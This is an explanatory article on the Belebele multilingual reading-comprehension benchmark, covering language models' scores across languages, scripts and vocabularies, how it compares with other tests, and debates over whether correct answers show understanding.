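Du and colleagues compared models' scores on the official translations of Belebele items with their scores on new translations of the same items. Models that had memorised the official translations should have done better on those, but the models tested did better on the new ones. This is fairly good evidence that memorised translations were not the main source of the scores. It doesn't show whether the models had seen the English questions, because a model that remembered the English would recognise a faithful new translation just as easily.

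## Scores of language models across languages

In 2023 the model with the highest English score on Belebele, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, had a lower average over all languages than models less than a fiftieth of its size. Bandarkar and colleagues gave it five solved English examples, and it answered 90.9% of the English questions correctly but averaged 48.0% over the 122 language variants. They also fine-tuned three encoder models, XLM-R, InfoXLM and XLM-V, which have 0.55 to 1.2 billion parameters and had learned from text in about 100 languages. These averaged 54% to 56% after fine-tuning on English multiple-choice questions, and 59% to 60% after fine-tuning on machine translations of such questions into all the target languages. None of them scored above 81.2% in English.

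The table gives some of the scores, in percent correct. The XLM-V column is for the version that practised on translated questions.

| Language | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | XLM-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.9 | 87.7 | 77.8 |
| French | 86.4 | 83.1 | 74.6 |
| Finnish | 79.3 | 77.9 | 73.0 |
| Swahili | 39.6 | 70.3 | 69.3 |
| Tamil | 33.2 | 32.8 | 67.4 |
| Burmese | 24.1 | 30.3 | 62.2 |
| Yoruba | 28.3 | 29.1 | 38.6 |
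| Tibetan | 25.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 |

Llama 2's average of 48% is a poor guide to its score in any one language. The model scored at least 70% in 32 variants, between 50% and 70% in 15, and below 50% in 75. The average counts every variant equally, so Luo has the same weight as Spanish, and Arabic, in its various forms, counts seven times.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Llama 2, because it was given only five example questions, while the encoders were fine-tuned on at least 67,500 English ones. Some of the encoders' lead may come from training on the question format. But fine-tuning in English can't teach a model Burmese, and XLM-V scored 56.6% in Burmese after fine-tuning on English questions alone, so it must have learned a fair amount of Burmese beforehand.

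### Training text, vocabulary and script

According to Bandarkar and colleagues, a model's score in a language depends mainly on how much text in that language it saw in training and how much it can carry over from related languages. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English and only 1.9% was identifiably in 26 other languages, whereas the encoders' developers had deliberately boosted the share of small languages. Larger models carry over more between languages. Llama 1's English score rose from 37.3% in its smallest version to 82.5% in its largest, and only the two largest versions scored clearly above chance in Japanese and Greek, which Meta didn't list among Llama 1's training languages.

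The researchers also found that models with larger vocabularies did better in low-resource languages. A model reads text as tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary, and splits text into many short pieces when the language has few entries on that list. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open model for Polish and other European languages, reports that Llama 2, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, uses 2.9 tokens per word for the preamble to the Polish constitution and 1.3 for its English translation.

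XLM-V and XLM-R give the cleanest comparison of vocabulary sizes, since they have the same architecture and training data but vocabularies of 902,000 and 250,000 tokens. After fine-tuning in English, their averages differed by only 1.6 points, but the gap was much larger in some small languages. XLM-V scored 57.1% in Haitian Creole and 49.0% in Tswana, against 35.2% and 30.8% for XLM-R. Large models give weaker evidence because they differ in many other ways. Still, Bielik's results suggest that enough training text can overcome the handicap of a small vocabulary. It has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and needs 3.2 of them per Polish word, yet it averages 83% on Belebele over 28 European variants.

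Belebele includes some languages in two scripts, which helps separate a model's knowledge of a language from its knowledge of the spelling. Llama 2 scored 61.7% on the Arabic questions in Arabic letters and 26.8% in Latin letters. InfoXLM scored 67.2% on the Sinhala questions in Sinhala letters and 34.2% in Latin letters. Bandarkar and colleagues had expected Latin letters to help in the South Asian languages, because the words would then break into pieces that also occur in English. This held only for Falcon, though GPT-3.5 did slightly better on Hindi in Latin letters (52.3% against 49.1%). They infer that the training data contained more text in the native scripts than the models' developers had documented.

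An Arabic speaker who knows the Latin alphabet could sound out the transliterated passage. The drop in the models' scores therefore probably reflects the spellings in their training data more than their knowledge of Arabic words and grammar, so a Belebele score applies to only one written form of a language.

### The same questions in English

The section on changed inputs described how Llama 2 Chat's average over 91 languages rose from 44.1% to 57.1% when Bandarkar and colleagues machine-translated the items into English. The results by language show where the gain came from:

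| Language | Original item | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 69.4 | 65.7 |
| Finnish | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 62.4 | 71.2 |
| Hindi | 42.0 | 62.8 |
| Malayalam | 30.1 | 63.0 |
| Kannada | 21.9 | 62.0 |
| Yoruba | 30.1 | 37.7 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 29.8 | 29.4 |

The model scored 62% on the questions in English but no better than chance on the same questions in Kannada, so its difficulty was with the language rather than the questions. The number of languages in which it scored at least 50% rose from 32 to 71.

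The model's best score on translated items, 71.2% for Chinese, was 7.6 points below its score on the original English items. Some of that gap probably comes from the translation program, which translated passages, questions and options separately.

Translation into English barely raised scores for Yoruba and did not raise them for Fulfulde. The program may translate these languages badly, or Belebele's versions may be hard to follow, and the scores fit either explanation. The experiment is from 2023 and used a model trained on very little non-English text. A current model trained on far more Hindi would presumably gain less from translation into English.

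### Open models in 2025 and 2026

*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) tests six open models, each with at least 7 billion parameters, on Belebele in six languages. It also lists each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training text. The table shows these results alongside Llama 2's 2023 scores.

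| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Llama 2 70B (2023) | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.4% | 90.9 | 79.4 | 93.3 |
| Spanish | 4.6% | 85.0 | 63.6 | 89.7 |
| French | 4.5% | 86.4 | 67.1 | 92.0 |
| Arabic | 0.66% | 61.7 | 51.2 | 88.7 |
| Hindi | 0.20% | 52.6 | 41.0 | 74.4 |
| Yoruba | 0.0009% | 28.3 | 28.1 | 40.9 |

Scores fall much more slowly than the amount of web text. French has about a tenth as many web pages as English, and the best model scored 1.3 points lower in French. Arabic has less than a sixtieth as many, and the model scored under 5 points lower. Text becomes very scarce somewhere between Hindi and Yoruba. English has roughly 48,000 times as much text in Common Crawl as Yoruba.

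Five of the six models scored between 28% and 31% in Yoruba, a little above chance. The sixth, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, scored 40.9%, although the paper's text puts all the Yoruba scores below 32%. Gemma 2 also had the highest score in every language except Hindi. It beat the much larger Llama 2 in all six languages, by 2 points in English and 27 in Arabic.

Ociepa and colleagues tested ten open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters on 28 European language variants. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had the highest average, 85.9%, followed by Bielik 11B v3 with 83.0% and Microsoft's phi-4 with 81.7%. The previous Bielik, which had the same vocabulary, scored 68.7%. The developers trained the new version on five times as much text, in 32 languages. This is probably the main reason for the 14-point rise, though they also changed the later stages of training.

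EuroLLM-9B, another of the ten models, was trained on FLORES, the source of Belebele's passages, but came eighth with 69.1%. Apparently, either seeing the passages in training helped little, or the model would have scored even lower without them.

Very small models have caught up with the large ones of 2023. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested models from three families on Belebele in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu and averaged the results:

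| Family | Model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | Model with 3 to 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 48.7 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 39.0 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 36.9 | 63.5 |

Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters averaged 56.5% over the same four languages in 2023. All three of the larger models here scored higher, though they are about a twentieth of its size. Both studies took the most probable answer letter as the model's choice, so the scoring method doesn't explain the difference.

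Belebele scores also depended strongly on model size in this study. The larger models scored 26 to 33 points higher than the smaller ones on Belebele, but only 9 to 10 points higher on a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, where even the larger models got fewer than a third of the questions right.

A higher average score can come from gains in a few languages or in many. In *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 further on text in 500 languages. On Belebele, their models had a lower average accuracy than comparable open models but beat them in a greater number of languages. Whether this is progress depends on whether the reader wants the best model for a particular language or the widest coverage.

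### Where the test still separates models

Ojewale and colleagues tested six models, whose scores spanned 14 points in English, 37 in Arabic and 13 in Yoruba. The better models all scored near the maximum in English, and nearly all six scored close to chance in Yoruba. The test distinguishes models best in languages between these extremes, where a model can read part of the material.

In English, Gemma 2 answered 840 of the 900 questions correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 833. If the two results are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.4 points, three times the difference. The test has even less room to distinguish stronger models, because a model at 98% can answer only 18 more questions correctly. GPT-4o was already within the human range in English in 2024, and the 25 models that Du and colleagues tested averaged 98.8%.

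Belebele therefore no longer separates strong models in English. The same is probably true of the other large European languages, since those 25 models did as well in German as in English. They scored 83.5% in Tamil, which leaves more room to distinguish models, though part of the shortfall may come from the translation.

Developers of the strongest models now mostly use other multilingual tests, which may be why so many published Belebele scores come from small open models. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) describes translated mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about general knowledge as the two dominant kinds.

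Strong models still differ in languages with less text, at least on other kinds of test. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) has 135 questions on early-grade literacy in Swahili. Grok-4.3 answered 91.1% of them correctly, GPT-5.4 Mini 80.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 65.9%. On *IndicParam* (2025), which covers low-resource languages of India, Gemini 2.5 averaged 58%, GPT-5 54.8% and Claude 4.5 43.5%. Neither is a reading-comprehension test, and *IndicParam* includes many general-knowledge questions, which a model may get wrong even if it reads Belebele passages perfectly well. But the Swahili result in particular makes it likely that current models would still differ on Belebele in languages such as Swahili or Yoruba.

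### Norwegian scores

NorQuAD has a lower ceiling than Belebele. The fine-tuned version of NorMistral-11B has already reached that ceiling, so NorQuAD can hardly rank fine-tuned models that are better than this one.

Prompted models had more room to improve in 2025. *NorEval* combines Belebele and NorQuAD into one reading score, rescaled to account for chance. The 19 open models it tested scored from 7.8, for NB-GPT-6B, to 67.3, for the instruction-trained version of Mistral-Nemo-12B. The original Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 63.4.

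The last two scores differ only slightly, even though instruction training produced a large gain on Belebele and a large loss on NorQuAD, as described earlier. Two models with the same combined score may therefore need quite different fixes. The 19 models don't include the strongest commercial ones.

### Agreement with other tests

If Belebele measures how well a model understands a language, its scores should correlate with those of other tests of understanding. Bandarkar and colleagues compared it with XNLI, the test on pairs of sentences, across 15 languages and three encoder models. The correlation was 0.85, so the two sets of scores share about 72% of their variation (0.85 squared). Belebele scores were about 10 points lower.

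This is decent support, since the tests have different tasks and writers. But both tests are translations from English, so awkward translation could lower both scores in the same languages. The comparison also rests on 45 pairs of scores from closely related models. The 15 languages mostly have plenty of text, so the comparison doesn't cover the low-resource languages for which researchers built Belebele.

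Ojewale and colleagues compared models' scores on Belebele with their scores on CL-IFEval, a set of 371 writing tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. The three best models on Belebele scored between 90% and 93% on it in English. On CL-IFEval, one of the three, Qwen3-8B, scored 87.6%, and the other two scored about 75%. Qwen3-8B's scores in English, French and Spanish were within 3 points of each other on Belebele but up to 31 points apart on CL-IFEval.

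The researchers take this as a sign that fixed question sets like Belebele give an incomplete picture of multilingual ability. They are right if the goal is to know how well a model will write in Spanish. But this is weaker evidence that Belebele misses differences in reading, because a model can understand an instruction to avoid commas and still fail to follow it through a whole essay. The translated instructions may also be harder to satisfy in Spanish than the originals were in English.

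Belebele was designed not to test cultural knowledge. Qwen2.5-14B scored higher than Bielik on Belebele's European average, but on 600 questions about Polish history, customs, literature and grammar, Bielik scored 71.8% and Qwen2.5-14B 26.7%. Someone choosing between them for Polish schools could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which test they used.

### Alignment with English

A model turns every sentence into long lists of numbers, called representations, as it processes the text. If it treats a Swahili sentence and its English translation as having the same meaning, their representations should be similar. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, tested whether this similarity, known as alignment, predicts Belebele accuracy. They used six models with 12 to 14 billion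 parameters and 44 languages, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They ran 997 FLORES sentences through each model in every language and reduced each sentence to a single list of numbers.
2. They measured how well each language's lists matched the English ones. One measure takes each sentence, looks for the English sentence with the most similar list, and counts how often that is the right translation. Another takes one position in the list at a time, correlates its values across the 997 sentences in the two languages, and averages the result over all positions.
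3. They correlated the alignment of each language with the model's Belebele accuracy in that language.

Several of the models averaged more than 80% on Belebele. The best correlation between a model's score in a language and how closely its representations of that language match its English ones was 0.70 for the base version of Gemma 3, between 0.85 and 0.95 for three other models, and 0.96 and 0.97 for the two versions of Ministral 3. For most of the models, then, this similarity predicts the score fairly well.

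These correlations are probably somewhat too high. Each is the highest result from 27 ways of measuring alignment, and the best way differed from model to model. Ministral 3 did extremely badly in Amharic, and a single outlying language can raise a correlation a lot. Nearly all the public FLORES sentences also appear in Belebele's passages, so a faulty translation of a passage would lower both alignment and accuracy, even if the model read the language perfectly.

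Al Ali and colleagues connect their work with the idea that language models use English internally as an intermediate language. The Belebele result fits this idea but doesn't single out English, because languages that aligned well with English usually aligned well with the other languages too. Alignment and accuracy may both simply result from the amount of training text. The translation results are better evidence, because when a model translated between two non-English languages, each language's alignment with English predicted translation quality at least as well as the alignment between the two languages did.

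If models do work this way, they ordinarily do something internally like what the 2023 experiment did with machine translation. A high Belebele score in Swahili would then reflect how well the model can connect Swahili text to meanings it learned through English. That is still a kind of reading, and many people read a second language through their first, but it would make a model more likely to miss distinctions that English doesn't have.

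### Errors of reasoning, fact and language

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that popular multilingual tests mostly measure something other than language. They sorted the errors a large Qwen3 model made in 11 languages on MT-AIME24, a set of translated competition mathematics problems, and INCLUDE, a set of exam questions from many countries. On MT-AIME24, all the errors in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the problem. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese came from gaps in factual knowledge. The models they examined wrote almost all of their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

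One study compared six open models (three, each with and without extended reasoning) on the mathematics test MT-AIME24, the knowledge test INCLUDE, and LMArena, a site where users vote on models' replies. The rank correlation with users' votes was −0.09 for MT-AIME24 and −0.26 for INCLUDE. The correlation with an English test of the same skill was much higher, at 0.94 for MT-AIME24 and 0.83 for INCLUDE.

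As an alternative, they propose round-trip translation, in which a model translates an English text into one or more other languages and back, and a second model grades how much of the meaning was preserved. Scores from this method had a correlation of 0.94 with users' votes. Open models scored above 88 out of 100 when the intermediate languages were well-resourced and below 50 when they were low-resource.

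The sorted errors are stronger evidence than the correlations. With only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to differ reliably from zero, so −0.09 and −0.26 are compatible with a moderate positive correlation. The votes covered seven well-resourced languages, and users may vote for a pleasant style as well as good language.

Belebele isn't among the tests in the study, and the criticism applies less to it. Its questions avoid difficult inference and the answers are in the passage, so a model has fewer chances to fail through bad reasoning or missing facts. The results for Kannada and Malayalam also suggest that language is the main obstacle, at least for Llama 2. But a strong model makes only a handful of errors in English or German, and someone would have to read those questions one by one to tell whether each error came from a misread passage, a careless slip or a faulty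 question.

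## Arguments about whether correct answers show understanding

Even when a model answers correctly by using the passage rather than a shortcut, researchers disagree about whether that amounts to understanding, partly because they use the term differently.

### Three levels of comprehension

In 1988, the psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed an influential model of reading comprehension in which a reader represents a text at three levels. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa used these levels to sort reading-test questions in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020). Their example is a story about a princess who climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep and wanders into a forest.

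| Level | What the reader has | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Surface structure | The words and grammar of each sentence | Who climbed out of the castle? |
| Textbase | The statements the text makes and the links between them | Where did the princess wander after escaping? |
| Situation model | One coherent picture of what the text describes, filled in from the reader's own knowledge | What would happen if her mother was not sleeping? |

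For the second question, a reader has to work out that "she" is the princess and that climbing out of the window was an escape. But Sugawara and colleagues point out that a solver might just look for a place, because the question asks "where". A question's level therefore doesn't guarantee how deeply the solver read.

In the ferry passage from the first section, the textbase includes the facts that the ferry stopped in March, the repair ended in May and a bus ran in between. A reader with a situation model can also work out that a passenger in April had to leave Vik by seven to reach Solnes by nine, because the bus took two hours, even though the passage does not include a departure time.

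Most Belebele questions seem to test the textbase. In the insect item, the reader has to connect "This" in one sentence with the folding of wings in the sentence before. Some NorQuAD questions, such as "Who murdered John Lennon?", need only grammar and vocabulary, while others require the reader to connect sentences. NorQuAD can't include the question about leaving Vik because the answer, "seven", does not occur in the passage. Belebele's format would allow it, but it is unlikely to appear there because the guidelines discourage questions that combine several facts.

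In 2018, Sugawara and colleagues labelled questions from 12 datasets by hand and found that multiple-choice questions tended to need a broader range of reasoning skills than span extraction. Belebele's multiple-choice questions are designed to require fewer of these skills, so that a wrong answer indicates difficulty with the language.

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) offer some support for that choice in *What does it mean to understand language?* They propose that the brain's language system produces only a shallow understanding, and that a reader understands a text deeply when this system passes information on to regions that model minds, objects and places. The language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog, and people with severe damage to these areas can keep their knowledge of the world. So far, there is strong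 evidence of this transfer to only a few of the other regions, mainly those for thinking about what other people believe.

If this account is right, knowing a language and understanding a situation are partly separate abilities in people. Belebele would then be a sensible test of whether a model knows Khmer, but a weak test of whether it can picture what a Khmer text describes.

### What the two tests leave out

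*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), which examines whether language models notice when a story is incoherent, cites a 1993 experiment in which readers immediately noticed when a story contradicted itself, even if the contradictory sentence fitted the sentences around it. A four-sentence Belebele passage leaves little room for such a contradiction. NorQuAD's passages are longer, but each answer is a single short span.

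Casto and colleagues give the example "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but doesn't make sense. Neither Belebele nor NorQuAD tests whether a model can detect sentences like this.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) discuss the sentence "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera." A reader has to guess that "a Napoleon" is a pose with one hand inside the coat. Belebele's writers were told to ask about what the passage states, and NorQuAD's answers have to appear in the passage, so neither test has much room for questions about this kind of implied meaning.

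For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues had crowd workers write 4,340 multiple-choice questions about passages from seven kinds of source. Questions about the author's attitude, or about the passage as a whole, were more common for argumentative and subjective passages than for expository ones. Belebele's passages mostly explain or describe, so there are few questions to ask about their tone. The study also found that a passage's length and readability made no significant difference to how hard the questions were, so harder passages would not make Belebele's questions much harder.

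A model answers Belebele with a letter and NorQuAD with a few words it can copy from the passage, so a model that reads Norwegian well but writes it badly could get full marks on both.

### Defining comprehension before testing it

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that test designers look for questions that seem difficult, when they should first decide what a reader ought to get out of a text. Dunietz and colleagues compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whatever gym exercises look hard. Question writers also skip things that seem obvious to people, although a machine may not know them.

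One proposed alternative for stories is a fixed set of four topics: where things are, what happens when, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. In one short story, a dog called Rover runs out into the rain and straight back inside. A complete answer to why he came back includes that it was raining, that rain falls on things outdoors and that most dogs dislike getting wet. Five annotators tried the method on 12 stories and agreed more on where things were when they sketched each scene first.

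The researchers then wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a dataset of English exams, asking for the same information in at least two ways. They gave the questions to two colleagues and to XLNet, a leading model at the time, which had scored 82% on RACE.

| | XLNet | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| All versions of a question right | 20% | 93% | 4% |

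XLNet answered 37% of the questions correctly, but it answered both versions of a question correctly only 20% of the time. Dunietz and colleagues see this drop as a sign of luck or unreliable cues. Some drop is expected, because a pair counts only if both answers are right. If XLNet's answers to the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got about 14% of the pairs right (0.37 squared), and if it had been fully consistent, 37%. Its 20% is closer to the unrelated case. The test was also harder than RACE because it had about five options per question instead of four, and it covered only two stories. A current model would presumably do much better, but the method would still be useful. For example, researchers could reword Belebele's 900 questions and count only those that a model gets right in both versions.

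Dunietz and colleagues also criticise both usual formats. Span extraction rules out questions about things a text implies without naming them, and multiple choice gives hints about the answer. Their four topics suit stories and would need replacing for Belebele's explanatory passages. But the criticism still applies to Belebele, because it has only one or two questions per passage and nobody specified in advance what a reader should know after reading it.

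Sugawara and colleagues (2020) approach the problem through the theory of educational testing. The psychologist Samuel Messick divided construct validity into six aspects, which they apply to reading tests:

| Aspect | What it asks about a reading test |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the skills that reading involves? |
| Substantive | Do test-takers reach their answers by the process the test is meant to measure? |
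| Structural | Does the scoring reflect the parts of the ability? |
| Generalizability | Do the scores hold for other models, datasets and settings? |
| External | Do the scores relate to other measures as expected? |
| Consequential | Can people rely on the scores in practice without unfair or harmful results? |

They consider the substantive aspect the most important and suggest asking questions that depend on one another. Before asking where the princess went after escaping, for example, a test could ask who escaped and from where. A model that gets the last question right and the first two wrong probably didn't find the answer by reading. Most Belebele passages have two questions, but answering one isn't a step towards answering the other.

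Wrong answers could also be evidence about understanding. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026), which builds artificial students on Kintsch's model, gives them stored misconceptions because many wrong answers come from stable false beliefs rather than chance. The distractors in the insect item likewise correspond to different misreadings. Published Belebele results usually give only the percentage of correct answers, not which wrong answers were chosen.

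### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Bender and Koller raise an objection that would apply even to a perfectly designed reading test. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out that intention. They argue that because intentions are about something outside language, a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning from its training data.

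The main illustration in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) is a story about an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen anything the messages are about. Then it cuts the cable and poses as one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages got that reply before. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest.

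Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends mainly on a link to objects. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists, and would recognise a postage stamp made of glass, because a stamp is defined by its relation to letters, payment and delivery. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning largely from how its concept relates to other concepts, and a model can learn many of these relations from text.

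Some researchers compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Gravity produces the movements and human concepts produce the text, so in both cases a learner may be able to infer the cause from its effects. Some experiments support this. Models trained only on text have recovered much of the structure of human colour perception, and programs have matched words across two languages without being told which words have the same meaning.

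Bender and Koller had anticipated the second kind of evidence. They wrote that if programs trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They answered that accurate translation might then not require understanding. This protects their argument, but if success at a task that seems to require meaning only shows that the task doesn't require it, no score on a text-based test could count against them.

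They also limit the argument in two ways that matter for Belebele and NorQuAD. It applies only to systems trained on text alone, and they accept that a model might learn some meaning from images or records of interaction. They exempt models trained on reading-comprehension data, because those datasets contain information about how pieces of text relate in meaning. The argument therefore does not cover an encoder fine-tuned on NorQuAD or many of today's strongest models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "large language model" for systems that also process images and computer code.

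In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), who report the survey in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, found strong intuitions on both sides and no methods able to settle the question. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) disputes a 2025 description of models as systems that "only manipulate the form of language". Part of its evidence is an informal test in which GPT-5 wrote grammatical but meaningless sentences as well as adults do. This is good evidence of a command of grammar, but a sceptic who thinks models have learned only form would expect the same result.

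### Two hypothetical models

How much these arguments matter in practice depends on the score. Suppose a model scores 95% on Belebele in English and 25% without the passages, and gives the same answers when someone rewords the questions or adds distracting sentences. It would pass all the tests in the section on changed inputs.

Dunietz and colleagues would take this as evidence that the model uses the passages, but not that it has understood everything important in them. Asking more questions about each passage would help to determine whether it has.

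Bender and Koller could still deny that the model understands, because the passage, question and options are all text. But one of their supporting arguments would look weaker. They wrote that the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people constantly find new things to say. A model that answers questions about newly written passages can't be relying on memorised replies alone.

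Piantadosi and Hill would presumably take the result as good evidence that the model has many of the right relations between concepts, but they hold that only its internal states can show what meanings it has.

Now suppose that a second model scores 95% in English and 25% in Kannada. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on text learns only form, whatever the language, so their argument doesn't predict or explain the gap. Conceptual role theory offers a simple explanation, which is that the model has the concepts but hasn't connected the Kannada words to them. The jump in Llama 2 Chat's Kannada score after translation into English fits this explanation well. So does the finding that a single internal pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

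The dispute about meaning therefore matters a great deal for the English score but very little for the gap. Both sides can agree that the second model doesn't know Kannada, if the Kannada items are sound and the model can answer in the required form.

### Surface matching and understanding

Much of the debate treats surface matching and understanding as different things. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the best evidence on whether they are, which comes from research on the internal workings of models.

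In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on addition in which numbers start again from zero at 113, as the hours on a clock do at 12. At first, the model memorised the sums it was trained on and got most new ones wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it solved nearly all the new ones. It had learned a general method, which represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. By switching off parts of the model at different stages of training, the researchers found that the general method had developed gradually alongside the memorised sums, and that accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only as the model lost what it had memorised.

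Memorising and calculating are different in kind, but this model did both for a while, in changing proportions. Beckmann and Queloz argue that large language models always combine different mechanisms in this way, and call the combination a "motley mix". For example, researchers found a part of a model that correctly distinguished valid from invalid arguments. Other parts, which respond to how plausible the content is, sometimes overrode it, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its content was implausible, such as apples being institutions. A model can thus use different kinds of mechanism to reach an answer and rely on each to a greater or lesser degree.

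Another experiment resembles an input ablation but removes part of the model instead of part of the passage. Researchers deleted the parts of a model's network that mattered only for a few specific inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to answer questions about a text in front of it. Running Belebele on a model altered this way would show how much of its score depends on stored facts. If the score stayed about the same, that would be good evidence of reading, but not proof, because shortcuts such as word matching work on many inputs and might also remain after the deletion.

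It is also not always clear what counts as a shortcut. Sugawara and colleagues (2020) point out that the label depends on how widely a pattern holds. They call a pattern a bias if it holds only in one dataset, common sense if it holds in everyday life, and factual knowledge if it always holds in the real world. A reader who guesses that folded wings help insects hide is using common sense, so the fault lies with the reading test rather than the reader. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether "shortcut" is still the right word if a huge system of statistical correlations can do everything that human understanding can, and suggest that this might be a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

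### What a behavioural test could show

If understanding is a separate kind of process, a test that scores only answers can rule out particular alternatives to it. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model had to choose the statement that fits an argument. BERT came close to human performance, but researchers found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT fell to about chance. Each shortcut researchers rule out makes understanding a more likely explanation, but they can only rule out shortcuts they have thought of.

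If understanding is a matter of degree, answers can show much more, because the range of questions a model can handle is part of understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) takes a similar approach, defining understanding through the questions a system can answer and the explanations it can give. On this view, Belebele measures a real but narrow part of understanding, and adding questions about implied meaning, tone and longer texts would measure more of it. Piantadosi and Hill's example of water fits this view. People used the word meaningfully before anyone knew that water was H₂O, and the discovery enriched its existing meaning.

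Some philosophers would reject both approaches. In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules in books. That person could score 100% on Belebele in Chinese without understanding the passages or the questions.

Tests for people have a milder form of the same problem. Examiners know roughly how people read, so they can usually assume that a student who answers correctly did so by reading. But people also get by with shallow understanding, for instance when half-listening to someone. Casto and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a behavioural measure of how deeply a person has understood a text.
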